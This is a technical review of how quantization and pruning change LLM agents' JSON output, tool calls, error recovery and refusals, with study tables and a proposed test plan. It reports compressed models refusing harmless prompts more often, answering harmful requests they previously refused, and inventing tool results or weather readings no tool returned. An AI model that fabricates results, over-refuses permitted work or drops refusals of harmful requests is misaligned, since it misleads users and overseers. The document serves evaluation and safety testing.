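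Few studies compare structured output at different bit widths, and most of those that stay at 4 bits or above find little difference. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) reports the same score, 62%, for 4-bit and 6-bit versions of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on an extraction task. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), 4-bit versions of three smaller Qwen 3.5 models scored between 1.3 points below and 8.0 points above their 16-bit originals, but none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

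Compression may still change how a model fails. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Quantization Affects Coding Agents* (2026), quantizing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with AWQ raised invalid returns from 21.7 to 29.0 per run, while wrong answers fell from 65.0 to 59.7. The pattern differed for other models in the study.

The most detailed comparison is *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, by Jakub Prejzner. It covers three Polish models: Bielik with 11 billion weights, a 7-billion-weight Bielik that its developers pruned and distilled from the larger one, and PLLuM, an unrelated model with 8 billion weights. Prejzner tested GGUF files of each model at six precisions on 67 tasks in a simulated weather service with five tools. The requests were mostly in Polish and the tool schemas in English, so a model had to turn an inflected city name into its basic form before using it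 as an argument. At every step the model had to write one JSON object, and it failed the whole task if the parser rejected even one. Prejzner ran each file twice, once without repair and once with a program that tried once to fix a malformed step.

| Tasks passed, without / with repair | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 81% / 81% | 84% / 85% | 75% / 76% | 54% / 60% | 72% / 72% | 4% / 7% |
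| Bielik 7B | 45% / 57% | 46% / 57% | 52% / 60% | 51% / 60% | 46% / 46% | 15% / 18% |
| PLLuM 8B | 19% / 22% | 18% / 21% | 10% / 13% | 22% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 1% / 1% |

All three models do much worse at 2 bits than at 3. Without repair, the 11B model failed 46 tasks at 2 bits that it had passed at 3, and passed one that it had failed. The 7B model lost 21 tasks and PLLuM lost 14, with no gains. Prejzner concludes that nobody should run these models below 3 bits as agents, and the evidence for that is strong. The results don't establish the same threshold for other models, because the test covered only three Polish-focused models of similar size.

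Precisions above 2 bits aren't necessarily safe. The 11B model's pass rate was 27 percentage points lower at 4 bits than at 8. It failed 19 tasks it had passed at 8 bits and passed one it had failed, then did better again at 3 bits. Prejzner has no explanation for the dip. The difference from neighbouring precisions was no longer statistically significant once he removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of tests. The study has no 16-bit runs, so it can't show what the 8-bit files had already lost.

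The models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, the 7B model's failed attempts typically ran to about 9,100 tokens over four steps. For the 11B model, 37 of 64 failures ended at the first step, with a well-formed final answer and no tool call. All but one of these 37 reported temperatures, forecasts or alerts that no tool had produced, and 15 repeated the 7.5°C from an example in the instructions. PLLuM mostly got the content wrong at every precision, although 72 to 92% of its steps parsed.

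So a badly damaged model can still write valid JSON. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, found the same in a 2-bit Llama 3.1 8B. The model's tool calls were strictly well formed in 102 of 120 attempts, but it usually repeated one call until it ran out of steps.

Repair helped the 7B model most because of one error. A correct call had the form `{"action": "call_tool", "tool": "convert_temperature", ...}`, but when the task included a third tool, the model often wrote `{"action": "convert_temperature", ...}` instead. A program can fix that easily. Repair let the model complete eight more tasks at 8 bits but no more at 3 bits, because there the model was failing in other ways.

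Those runs used greedy decoding. When Prejzner sampled from the 8-bit 11B model at temperature 0.7, two seeds passed 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks, while a third passed eight and produced many malformed objects. The 3-bit version had the same kind of outlier. A schema test of this model with one seed could therefore give very different results depending on the seed.

### Right answers marked wrong

Prejzner also found several faults in his own scoring, one of which changed the main result. In an early version of the tasks, the expected answers included averages such as 7.76. A model that rounded an intermediate value to one decimal place got a slightly different answer and failed. This affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures and made the collapse seem to occur between 4 and 3 bits (*p* = 0.02). Prejzner then chose temperatures for the tasks so that rounding made no difference, and the drop between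 4 and 3 bits was no longer significant.

In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, the models often gave the final answer as the wrong type. The schema required text, but they returned answers such as `{"answer": 46.4}`, with the right number but no quotation marks. On ten tasks that needed four tool calls, the 8-bit 11B model passed two when quotation marks were required and nine when Prejzner accepted answers without them. The 7B model went from none to seven, though in that count Prejzner also excused a mistaken extra call that the parser had rejected.

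A tester who relaxes a format rule still has to check the value. On easier tasks in the same set, 31 answers from the 11B model had the same error codes and also a wrong number, such as 59 instead of 46.4.

On another group of tasks, the scorer failed any model that used a tool, although the instructions didn't forbid it. Prejzner added the rule to the instructions and reran the tasks at 8 and 4 bits. The two Bielik models still passed at most one task in ten, so the missing rule had not caused the low scores.

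### Repair that reverses a comparison

Lenient code can distort a comparison as much as strict code. Hu compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B recovered from a failed tool call. The test used twenty order-management tasks, each with five different sets of instructions. During each task, one tool call failed but would succeed if repeated unchanged.

The instructions required a single JSON object per turn and a plain number as the final amount, but the test software silently corrected output that broke these rules. It extracted the first JSON object from any surrounding text and evaluated expressions such as `200.0 * 0.5`. Under the shortest instructions, 30 of the 8-bit Llama's 38 successes depended on these corrections, compared with only 3 of the 4-bit Llama's 20.

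Hu had logged each repair, so he could score the same outputs again without it. The table gives the 8-bit Llama's lead over the 4-bit one under those instructions, in percentage points:

| Tasks included | With repair | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Those each version could do when no tool failed | −17.5 | −42.9 |
| Those both versions could do when no tool failed | 0 | −33.3 |
| All twenty, counting the others as failures | +28.3 | −15.0 |

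On all twenty tasks, the 8-bit version scores 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version with repair and 15.0 points lower without it, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. With repair, the 4-bit version seems better in the top row only because it qualified for 10 tasks, while the 8-bit version qualified for 19, including harder ones. A release decision should therefore be based on all twenty tasks.

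Qwen submitted an arithmetic expression in just one of 165 successes, so strict scoring hardly changed its results. The instructions mattered more. With repair, its 8-bit version trailed by 28.3 points under one set of instructions and led by 17.5 under another. Twenty tasks built from two templates are too few to establish which precision recovers better in general. The reversal between scoring methods is still a convincing warning, because Hu changed nothing except the scoring.

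### Strict and repaired rates

Both studies lead to the same rule: log validity before repair, and report the rates with and without it. In practice, the tester should:

1. Save the raw text before any other code changes it.
2. Run the product's parser and validator on that text with all repair switched off. This gives the strict rate.
3. Apply the product's own repair code and record every change it makes, such as removing surrounding text or turning `"12"` into 12.
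4. Validate the result again and check its values. This gives the repaired rate.

If the product uses that repair code, the repaired rate should count most in the release decision, since it measures what users get. The strict rate shows how much the model depends on the code. If the compressed model needs repair on 8% of outputs and the original on 1%, a later change to the parser could break the compressed model but not the original.

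A repaired output needs a second validation because one error often hides another. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) collected 3,997 outputs from nine commercial models given a schema in their instructions. The most common failure was JSON wrapped in the triple backticks of a Markdown code block. Only 48.0% of these 681 outputs fitted the schema after Verma removed the backticks. Most of the others had a field that was too long, which the original parsing error had hidden.

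Comparing only the first error in each output can be misleading. If the original model tends to add backticks and the compressed one doesn't, the compressed model may appear to have a new problem with long fields, even though the original's fields were just as long.

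## Testing tool calls

A tool call can parse and fit its schema but still refund the wrong customer. Tool calls change things outside the conversation, so a tester has to check the action and its arguments as well as the format.

### Six things to check

For example, a shop's AI assistant might have three tools: `get_order`, `refund_order` and `cancel_order`. A customer writes that order 0241 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop refunds only orders delivered in the last 30 days, so the model should look up the order, check the delivery date and then issue the refund.

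| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Whether to call | The model writes "I have refunded your order" and calls nothing |
| Which tool | It calls `cancel_order`, or `issue_refund`, which isn't on the list |
| Well-formed arguments | It leaves out the order number |
| Argument values | It refunds order 0214 |
| Order of calls | It issues the refund before looking up the delivery date |
| Recovery after an error | `get_order` times out once, and the model makes up a date |

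The software automatically rejects a call with an unlisted tool name or a missing order number. It doesn't reject the other errors, so testers need a reference answer for each request, or a rule such as "`get_order` comes before `refund_order`", to find them.

Error rates for these checks can mislead if the tester divides by the number of calls. Suppose 1,000 requests need a call. The original model calls a tool every time and gets 50 arguments wrong, while the compressed model makes only 600 calls and gets 24 wrong. The error rate per call falls from 5% to 4%, but the number of failed requests rises from 50 to 424 because the compressed model also missed 400 calls.

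### How errors add up over a task

Agents often make many tool calls in one task. If errors are independent, the formula for premature stops, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies here too, with *p* as the chance that a call goes wrong and *n* as the number of calls. For a task with 20 calls, the chance of at least one error is 18% at an error rate of 1% per call and 33% at 2%. A compressed model that scores one percentage point worse on single calls may so make an error in 15 more of every 100 such tasks. Kimi gives this compounding as its reason for testing tool calls separately.

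Some errors don't ruin the task, because a tool usually returns an error message and the model can try again. If it recovers from half of its errors, the 18% falls to about 10%. Errors also tend to cluster, since a model that has misunderstood a task often repeats the same mistake. The same number of errors is then concentrated in fewer tasks.

### Twice as many bad calls and almost the same score

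*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of compressed agents. It used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests in conversation with a simulated customer. In the retail setting, only the agent has tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the customer has tools too. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but it has to ask the customer to check the phone's status bar or run a speed test. Barres and Dong found that agents do much worse when they have to guide a user than when they work alone.

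Jang and colleagues tested four Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models in both telecom and retail, and two Qwen 3.5 models in telecom only, which makes ten combinations. They ran each combination with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, on 114 tasks with four attempts per task, or 456 episodes. The simulated customer was always the same 16-bit model. In telecom they counted calls to tools that weren't on the agent's list, and in retail they counted calls that referred to a customer, order or other record that didn't exist.

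| Setting and model | Score, 16-bit → 4-bit | Bad calls, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% → 65.4% | 19.5% → 38.3% |
| Telecom, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% → 50.7% | 19.3% → 23.1% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% → 96.9% | 0.4% → 0.5% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% → 96.3% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% → 96.3% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% → 95.2% | 0.6% → 0.4% |
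| Retail, Gemma-4-31B | 47.5% → 52.1% | 1.8% → 2.2% |
| Retail, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8% → 47.6% | 4.2% → 5.7% |
| Retail, Qwen-3.6-27B | 53.3% → 54.2% | 1.7% → 1.6% |
| Retail, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9% → 60.4% | 1.8% → 1.7% |

None of the score changes is significant after correction for the number of tests. The rate of bad calls rose significantly in only two of the ten rows, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B in telecom, and for the Qwen model it stayed near 1%. The study's main finding therefore rests on one model in one setting, Gemma-4-31B in telecom, where the rate rose by 18.8 points (95% interval 14.0 to 23.6). At 8 bits, that model's rate was 17.0%, slightly below the original's, so the increase appeared between 8 and 4 bits.

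Almost all of the unlisted names were real tools that belonged to the customer. The most common was `can_send_mms`, which the original tried to call 148 times and the 4-bit model 484 times. Of the 4-bit model's 1,646 bad calls, only three named a tool that the original had never misused. Quantization made an existing mistake more frequent, which fits the idea that small errors change decisions that were already close.

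For example, in one pair of episodes, a customer couldn't send picture messages, and both versions of the model found that the phone was stuck on a 2G network. The original asked the customer to run the checks. The 4-bit model also got the network setting fixed, but it kept trying to call the customer's tools itself, often repeating a call that had just failed. The benchmark ended the episode after the model's tenth error and scored it zero.

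Jang and colleagues recommend measuring the original model's error rate before quantizing, reasoning that quantization has little to amplify if the model rarely makes an error. The starting rate is a reasonable rough guide to the size of the risk, since every model that began below 1% stayed below 1.3%, but it doesn't predict which models get worse. Gemma-4-26B-A4B began at 19.3% and hardly changed, while Qwen-3.5-27B got worse even though it started with a lower rate than two Qwen models that didn't. The team also used a different 4-bit recipe for each family, which may explain some of the difference between Gemma and Qwen.

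### How the error allowance hides the damage

τ²-bench lets an agent make ten failed calls before it ends the episode. To see how much this allowance matters, Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with smaller ones. For an allowance of *K*, they counted the share of episodes that succeeded with at most *K* failed calls:

| Failed calls allowed | Gap between 16-bit and 4-bit Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|
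| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 16.7 points |

Cutting the allowance from ten to two lowered the original model's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit model's by about 25. In the other nine combinations, the gap widened by at most 0.2 points.

The 4-bit model made 3.64 failed calls per episode and the original made 1.45, but both recovered from 55% of failures. The 4-bit model therefore had to recover more often, and the allowance was large enough for it to do so. Failures also clustered within episodes. If failures were independent and occurred at the original's rate, about 0.4% of seven-call episodes would contain five or more, but 11% of the original's episodes and 38% of the 4-bit model's did.

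The allowance explains only part of this. At 4 bits, the agent used up all ten errors and scored zero in 46 episodes, compared with 5 for the original model. Those 41 extra episodes are 9% of the total, yet the score fell by only 1.3 points. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage was in episodes the agent would have failed anyway. The original model fails a third of the benchmark's tasks, so there are many such episodes.

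The figures for smaller allowances are projections from the existing logs, and nobody has rerun the benchmark with a stricter limit. They are probably close to what a rerun would produce, because a hard limit changes nothing until an episode reaches it. It is less certain how well they apply to a product. If the product uses constrained decoding to restrict tool names to the list, the model can't make these bad calls, but it might instead call a listed tool that doesn't help.

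Any team that logs failed calls can make the same calculation with its own limit. If the shop assistant hands over to a person after two failed calls, the team would compare scores at *K* = 2.

### What a repair prompt changed

Jang and colleagues also tried a remedy on five of the telecom models at all three precisions. A program checks every call before it reaches the tools. If the name isn't on the list or the arguments don't fit the schema, the model gets an error message and up to three attempts to correct the call.

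| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit with repair | 4-bit with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to unlisted tools | 19.5% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Episodes that used up ten errors | 5 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 66.7% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 71.3% |

The 4-bit model scored 5.9 points higher with repair than without it (95% interval 1.1 to 10.8) and outscored the unrepaired original. But the 5.9-point gain was the only significant change among 15 comparisons. Its *p*-value was 0.017, and chance alone would produce at least one value that small about 23% of the time. The data also don't establish that repair helps the 4-bit model more than the 16-bit one. The estimated difference is 3.7 points, with an interval of −3.2 to 10.7.

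The fall from 38.3% to 2.9% also needs careful interpretation, because the logs keep only the call that passed the check. The rate therefore leaves out every attempt that the repair program rejected. In one sample episode, the program stepped in at four turns, and the episode still counted as free of tool-name errors. The model may be making the mistake nearly as often as before, with the program catching it. That is good enough for a product that ships with the repair program, but a tester should still record the rate before repair, as with JSON.

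### Whether to call a tool at all

Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier, the test that exposed the faults in Kimi K2's template on vLLM, treats the decision to call as a separate measure. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents it as a way to choose a provider by performance and not only by cost and speed. The test sends the same 4,000 requests to Moonshot's official service and to another provider, and compares the responses on which each one called a tool:

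precision = requests on which both called / requests on which the provider called

recall = requests on which both called / requests on which the official service called

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the provider's calls that fit their schemas. It covers only the calls the provider made, so it doesn't reflect calls the provider should have made but didn't.

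Moonshot AI ran its own service several times to set a tolerance for F1. The runs of K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, averaged 76% with a low of 75.81%, so the company accepts a provider that scores above 73%. K2 0905, the September 2025 version of K2, averaged 84%, and its limit is 80%. If each run makes as many calls as the published one, an F1 of 76% means that two runs of the official K2 Thinking disagree about calling a tool on nearly a quarter of requests. A tester who required 95% agreement from a compressed version would be asking for far more than the original achieves.

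Here are some of the results from November 2025:

| Model and service | Responses with a call | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905, Moonshot AI | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| K2 0905, vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 1,958 | reference | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2% | 96.5% |
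| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |

Every call from Groq's service fit its schema, but the service failed at deciding whether to call a tool. vLLM decided acceptably, but a quarter of its calls were invalid. A test that used only one of these measures would have passed one of the faulty services.

Testers should report missed and unnecessary tool calls separately, because F1 doesn't show which kind of error is more common. If the published official run was the reference, Groq's service missed about 470 of the official service's calls and made about 240 that the official service didn't. On K2 Thinking, Chutes missed fewer than 50 and made about 1,750 extra. A model that called a tool on every request would reach an F1 of 66%, only seven points below the limit for K2 Thinking.

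These results don't isolate the effect of compression, because the providers differ in engine, template, parser and settings, and may also differ in precision. The published table records none of these. Faults in serving software alone can remove most of a model's tool calls, as vLLM's debugging showed. The same method can test compression if the original model replaces the official service as the reference and runs on the same stack as the compressed model. EvalScope's documentation describes a public half of the test set, which contains 2,000 requests with the official service's decisions. In its sample request, the model has a search tool and a web-page reader, the customer writes "Look" after a long and cryptic chat, and the official service calls neither tool. Because providers are scored against the official decisions, one that made a better choice than Moonshot's service would lose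 points.

There is direct evidence that quantization can make a model either more or less likely to call a tool. *Beyond Accuracy: How Quantization Affects Coding Agents*, the coding study described earlier, gave four models 115 programming problems, three times each, and let them run their code up to five times before submitting. No 4-bit version lost a significant amount of accuracy. But the original Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded 17 times without running its code and 10 times after running it, while the AWQ version never succeeded without running its code and succeeded 25 times after running it. The researchers found the same shift when they treated each problem as one unit.

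By contrast, Devstral, a coding model with 24 billion weights, tried to run code less often after compression. It tried on 42.0% of problems at 16 bits and on 21.4% after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ. The share of problems with valid calls fell from 8.7% to 1.2%. Most of its calls broke the schema even before compression, so the parser or template may not have suited the model. Running code more or less often could matter to a user even at equal accuracy, since extra runs take time and a program that the model never ran is more likely to behave unexpectedly.

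The prompts should include requests on which the model must not call a tool. Prejzner's study, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, had ten such tasks. The 11-billion-weight Bielik called no tools at either 8 or 4 bits. It passed one task at 8 bits and none at 4, but the two versions failed in different ways. The 8-bit version answered, but in eight tasks it averaged all four temperature readings instead of the two it was supposed to use. The 4-bit version refused, saying it couldn't comply because it doesn't use tools, and in six tasks it repeated this until it ran out of steps.

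### Tool skills after quantization and pruning

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, cover pruning as well as quantization. One of their benchmarks, T-Eval, divides tool use into six skills, such as planning the steps, choosing a tool and reviewing the result. It tests most of them twice, once with answers in plain text and once in JSON. These are the overall scores:

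| Version | InternLM2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Half the weights pruned, any pattern (Wanda) | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| Half the weights pruned, 2:4 pattern (Wanda) | 47.7% | 53.1% |
| Half the weights pruned, 2:4 pattern (SparseGPT) | 35.7% | 44.6% |

Quantization to 4 bits did little harm on average, while 2:4 pruning lowered average scores by 17 to 37 points. Some single skills changed greatly in ways these averages don't show. With AWQ, InternLM's score for planning in JSON fell from 73.7% to 45.3%, while its score for planning in plain text rose from 44.3% to 48.5%. With 2:4 Wanda pruning, its score for choosing a tool rose from 85.7% to 95.8% in plain text but fell from 66.4% to 18.1% in JSON. The pruned model could still identify the right tool but often couldn't write its choice in the required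 format.

Compression harmed performance in JSON more than in plain text for most of the pruned models, but not for all the quantized ones, although the researchers conclude that the pattern is consistent. GPTQ raised Qwen's score for following instructions in JSON from 53.3% to 75.7% and lowered it in plain text from 95.0% to 80.5%.

WorfBench, another benchmark in the study, is relevant to the order of tool calls. The model writes out the steps of a task, which are then compared with a reference plan. The researchers report that most compression methods kept scores within 5% of the original model's. AWQ left the score of Qwen2.5-14B unchanged at 0.69, but GPTQ cut it to 0.36. A larger Qwen model lost only 0.03 with GPTQ, so the 14B GPTQ file may have been faulty.

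The study's results don't support its best-known claim, that 4-bit quantization lowers accuracy on real-world tasks by 10 to 15%. Averaged over the five tasks, the original Qwen2.5-7B made 26.5% progress towards the goals, the AWQ version 26.6% and the GPTQ version 24.0%. The corresponding figures for InternLM are 17.0%, 16.1% and 17.8%. Scores on some individual tasks fell a lot, but others rose. Parts of the T-Eval results also look unreliable, because three differently compressed versions of Mistral-7B have identical scores in all eleven columns.

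Distilled models did badly too. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model scored 43.6% on T-Eval, compared with 70.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both have 7 billion weights, so the gap reflects a difference in training rather than size. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's teacher model lacked strong tool skills. Anyone distilling a model for an agent should check that the teacher can use tools well and that the training text contains tool calls.

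### Recovery after an error

Jang and colleagues' recovery rate covers errors that the model made itself. Tools can also fail when the model has made no mistake, and the model should then try again or report that it can't finish. Hu's order-management tasks tested both responses. Besides the temporary failures described earlier, one experiment included a tool that never recovered, and the correct response was to report the failure.

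With the first set of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 83% of temporary failures at 5 to 8 bits and from 56% at 3 and 4 bits. The two percentages come from different sets of tasks. On the eleven tasks that the model could do in both precision ranges when no tool failed, it recovered better at the higher precisions on five and equally well on six, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063).

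The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much. On nine tasks that the 3-bit Llama could do under all five sets of instructions when nothing failed, it recovered from faults 67 to 100% of the time under four sets and never under the fifth. In 31 of its 32 failures under the fifth set, it reported a temporary fault as permanent and gave up. For Qwen2.5-7B, which precision did better depended on the instructions. A recovery test therefore needs to use the product's exact instructions.

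When the tool stayed down, the 3-bit version of Llama invented a result in 3 of 38 cases, and no version at 4 bits or above did. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but making up an order total is worse than reporting the failure, so a tester should count invented results separately.

### One test for each check

These six tests are for the invented shop assistant. The first four use 3,200 stored conversations, each ending just before the model's next turn. In half of them, the next turn should be a tool call. The other two tests run complete tasks against simulated tools, so a mistaken refund costs nothing. Both models run on the production stack with the production instructions and sampling settings, and the software logs every call before any repair.

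| Check | Prompts | Event counted | Blocking result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | All 3,200 conversations, with the two halves counted separately | No call where one is due, or a call where none is due | Upper limit on the increase is 2 points or more in either half |
| Which tool | The 1,600 that need a call | The call names an unlisted tool or the wrong listed one | Upper limit on the increase is 1 point or more |
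| Well-formed arguments | The same 1,600 | The arguments fail the product's validator | Upper limit on the increase is 1 point or more |
| Argument values | The same 1,600 | A value differs from every answer on the reference list | Upper limit on the increase is 2 points or more |
| Order of calls | 473 different tasks | A refund or cancellation runs before a lookup it depends on | Two or more violations |
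| Recovery | 800 different tasks; one call fails once in half of them and permanently in the others | The model doesn't finish after a temporary failure, or doesn't report a permanent one | Upper limit on the increase is 3 points or more |

The upper limits are 95% limits on the difference from the original model, calculated from breaks and repairs as for the order emails. Singh's planning formula gives the compressed model an 80% chance of passing with 1,600 conversations and a tolerance of 2 points if the two models are equally good and the result flips on no more than about 10% of conversations. At a tolerance of 1 point, that maximum falls to 2.6%. Sampling alone can change many decisions to call a tool, so the team should run the original model twice before settling on these numbers.

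A model that passes the first test makes nearly as many of the necessary calls as the original, so the next three counts can be compared between the two models. The limit on calls made in the wrong order doesn't depend on the original's results, because the shop loses money on a refund it doesn't owe whichever model issues it. If a model violates the order in at most one of 473 tasks, the team can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below 1%. The recovery test counts all 800 tasks, including those that one of the models can't do even when every tool works.

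To confirm that the tests can fail, the team can swap the descriptions of `refund_order` and `cancel_order`, which should sharply increase the number of calls to the wrong tool. For the recovery test, the team can replace the tools' error messages with empty replies. If the model still finishes as many tasks as before, it probably never received the simulated failures.

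## Testing whether refusals change

Compression can make a model answer requests it used to refuse, refuse requests it used to answer, or do both. Tests of stopping and format can't detect these changes.

### Four outcomes for each prompt

The tester sends every prompt to both the original and compressed models and labels each reply as a refusal or an answer. A refusal flip occurs when the compressed model answers a prompt that the original refused, or refuses one that the original answered.

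Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, looked for such flips in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights alone and rounded only the attention cache, using greedy decoding. Their percentages for Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, on 320 harmful requests from a set called HarmBench, correspond to these counts:

| | Compressed refuses | Compressed answers | Total |
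|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 91 | 23 | 114 |
| Original answers | 16 | 190 | 206 |
| Total | 107 | 213 | 320 |

The refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but 23 of the 114 prompts originally refused (20.2%) were answered. The net change was small because 16 other prompts changed from answers to refusals. The paper lists 20.2% as the "flip rate", but its formula for that measure divides by all prompts, which would give 7.2%. Changes in both directions affected 12.2% of all prompts. Flip rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

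The refusal rate can rise even when a model stops refusing many requests. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the same model refused 328 with its original cache and 330 with a 3-bit cache. It stopped refusing 56 requests and started refusing 58 others.

### Separate tables for harmful and harmless prompts

A new refusal is usually an improvement on a harmful prompt and a fault on a harmless one, so a single table for both would mix improvements with faults. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.6% of the HarmBench requests, up from 65.3%, but it also answered 25 requests that it had refused before, 12.0% of its former refusals. On the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, which are worded like harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. The model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its perplexity had also risen almost fivefold, so some of the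 responses counted as refusals may have been broken text.

Flips on harmless prompts can cancel out too. When Kaya ran a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B on the XSTest prompts, it stopped refusing 15 and started refusing 14. Averages over several models hide even more. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average refusal rate on the same prompts moved from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, while one Qwen2.5 model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

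Both sets of prompts should include every language the product supports. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization weakened safety most outside English.

### Refusals lost while text quality holds

A team might check text quality first and test refusals only if quality has dropped. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The versions included GGUF files at up to seven precisions and 11 four-bit files made with AWQ or GPTQ. Each version received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

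Kadadekar classed a file as a hidden danger if its quality was at most 2 points below the original's but its refusals of harmful requests had fallen by at least 10 points. Nine files met this definition, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ. The quality score here is BERTScore, which measures how close the output is in meaning to a reference text:

| File | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
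|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

All seven would have passed a check of quality alone. But an 8-point rise in a small model's quality after rounding to 4 bits is odd. The GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ files ran on different software, so a change of template or settings may explain part of the gap. The study is strong evidence that refusals should be tested, but weaker evidence that rounding alone caused losses this large.

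The format affected refusal rates more than the number of bits did. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, none of the six models' refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 percentage points, with refusals labelled by a model judge.

Perplexity is not a reliable substitute for a refusal test either. The 4-bit cache raised Mistral-7B's perplexity by only 3%, yet the model lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals. Xu and colleagues describe this as a silent loss of safety, but the model also gained 44 refusals while losing 50. The loss was clearer in their vLLM test, where Qwen2.5-7B had refused 99 of 100 harmful requests but answered 7 of those 99 with one 8-bit cache format and 30 with another. An operator can change the cache format in the launch settings without touching the weight file, so a refusal test has to use the same format as production.

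### Whether quantization harms refusals or only disturbs them

These losses may occur because quantization damages refusals in particular, or because any change to the weights of the same size pushes borderline decisions one way or the other. Kaya compared these explanations using small chat models and two sets of harmful requests: the stress test described earlier and 400 adversarially worded requests, which the models received without any special setup.

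The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled more requests than the original in the stress test, while the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fewer of the adversarial requests (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not simply become safer. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

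Kaya then built altered copies of the two models that had shifted. In the four-weight example at the start, rounding changed the weights by 0, +0.02, −0.02 and 0. A shuffled copy applies the same errors to different weights, and a mirror copy reverses their signs. Kaya made three shuffled copies of each model, three with random noise of the same size, one mirror copy, and two with the real error halved or doubled. The table gives the change in the share of harmful requests fulfilled, in percentage points:

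| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

These results give some support to the first reading. The real error moved each model further than any of the six controls did, and a larger dose moved it further still. The estimates for the mirror copies have the opposite sign, though neither is significant by itself. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

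That conclusion is sound for these two files, but it doesn't mean that quantization generally weakens refusals. The two shifts are in opposite directions, and some random errors also moved Llama by 6 or 7 points. A random error might well respond to mirroring and scaling in the same way, but Kaya didn't test this. The main comparisons also cover only cases where the real error had already produced a shift, so the real error looks more unusual than it might in an unselected sample.

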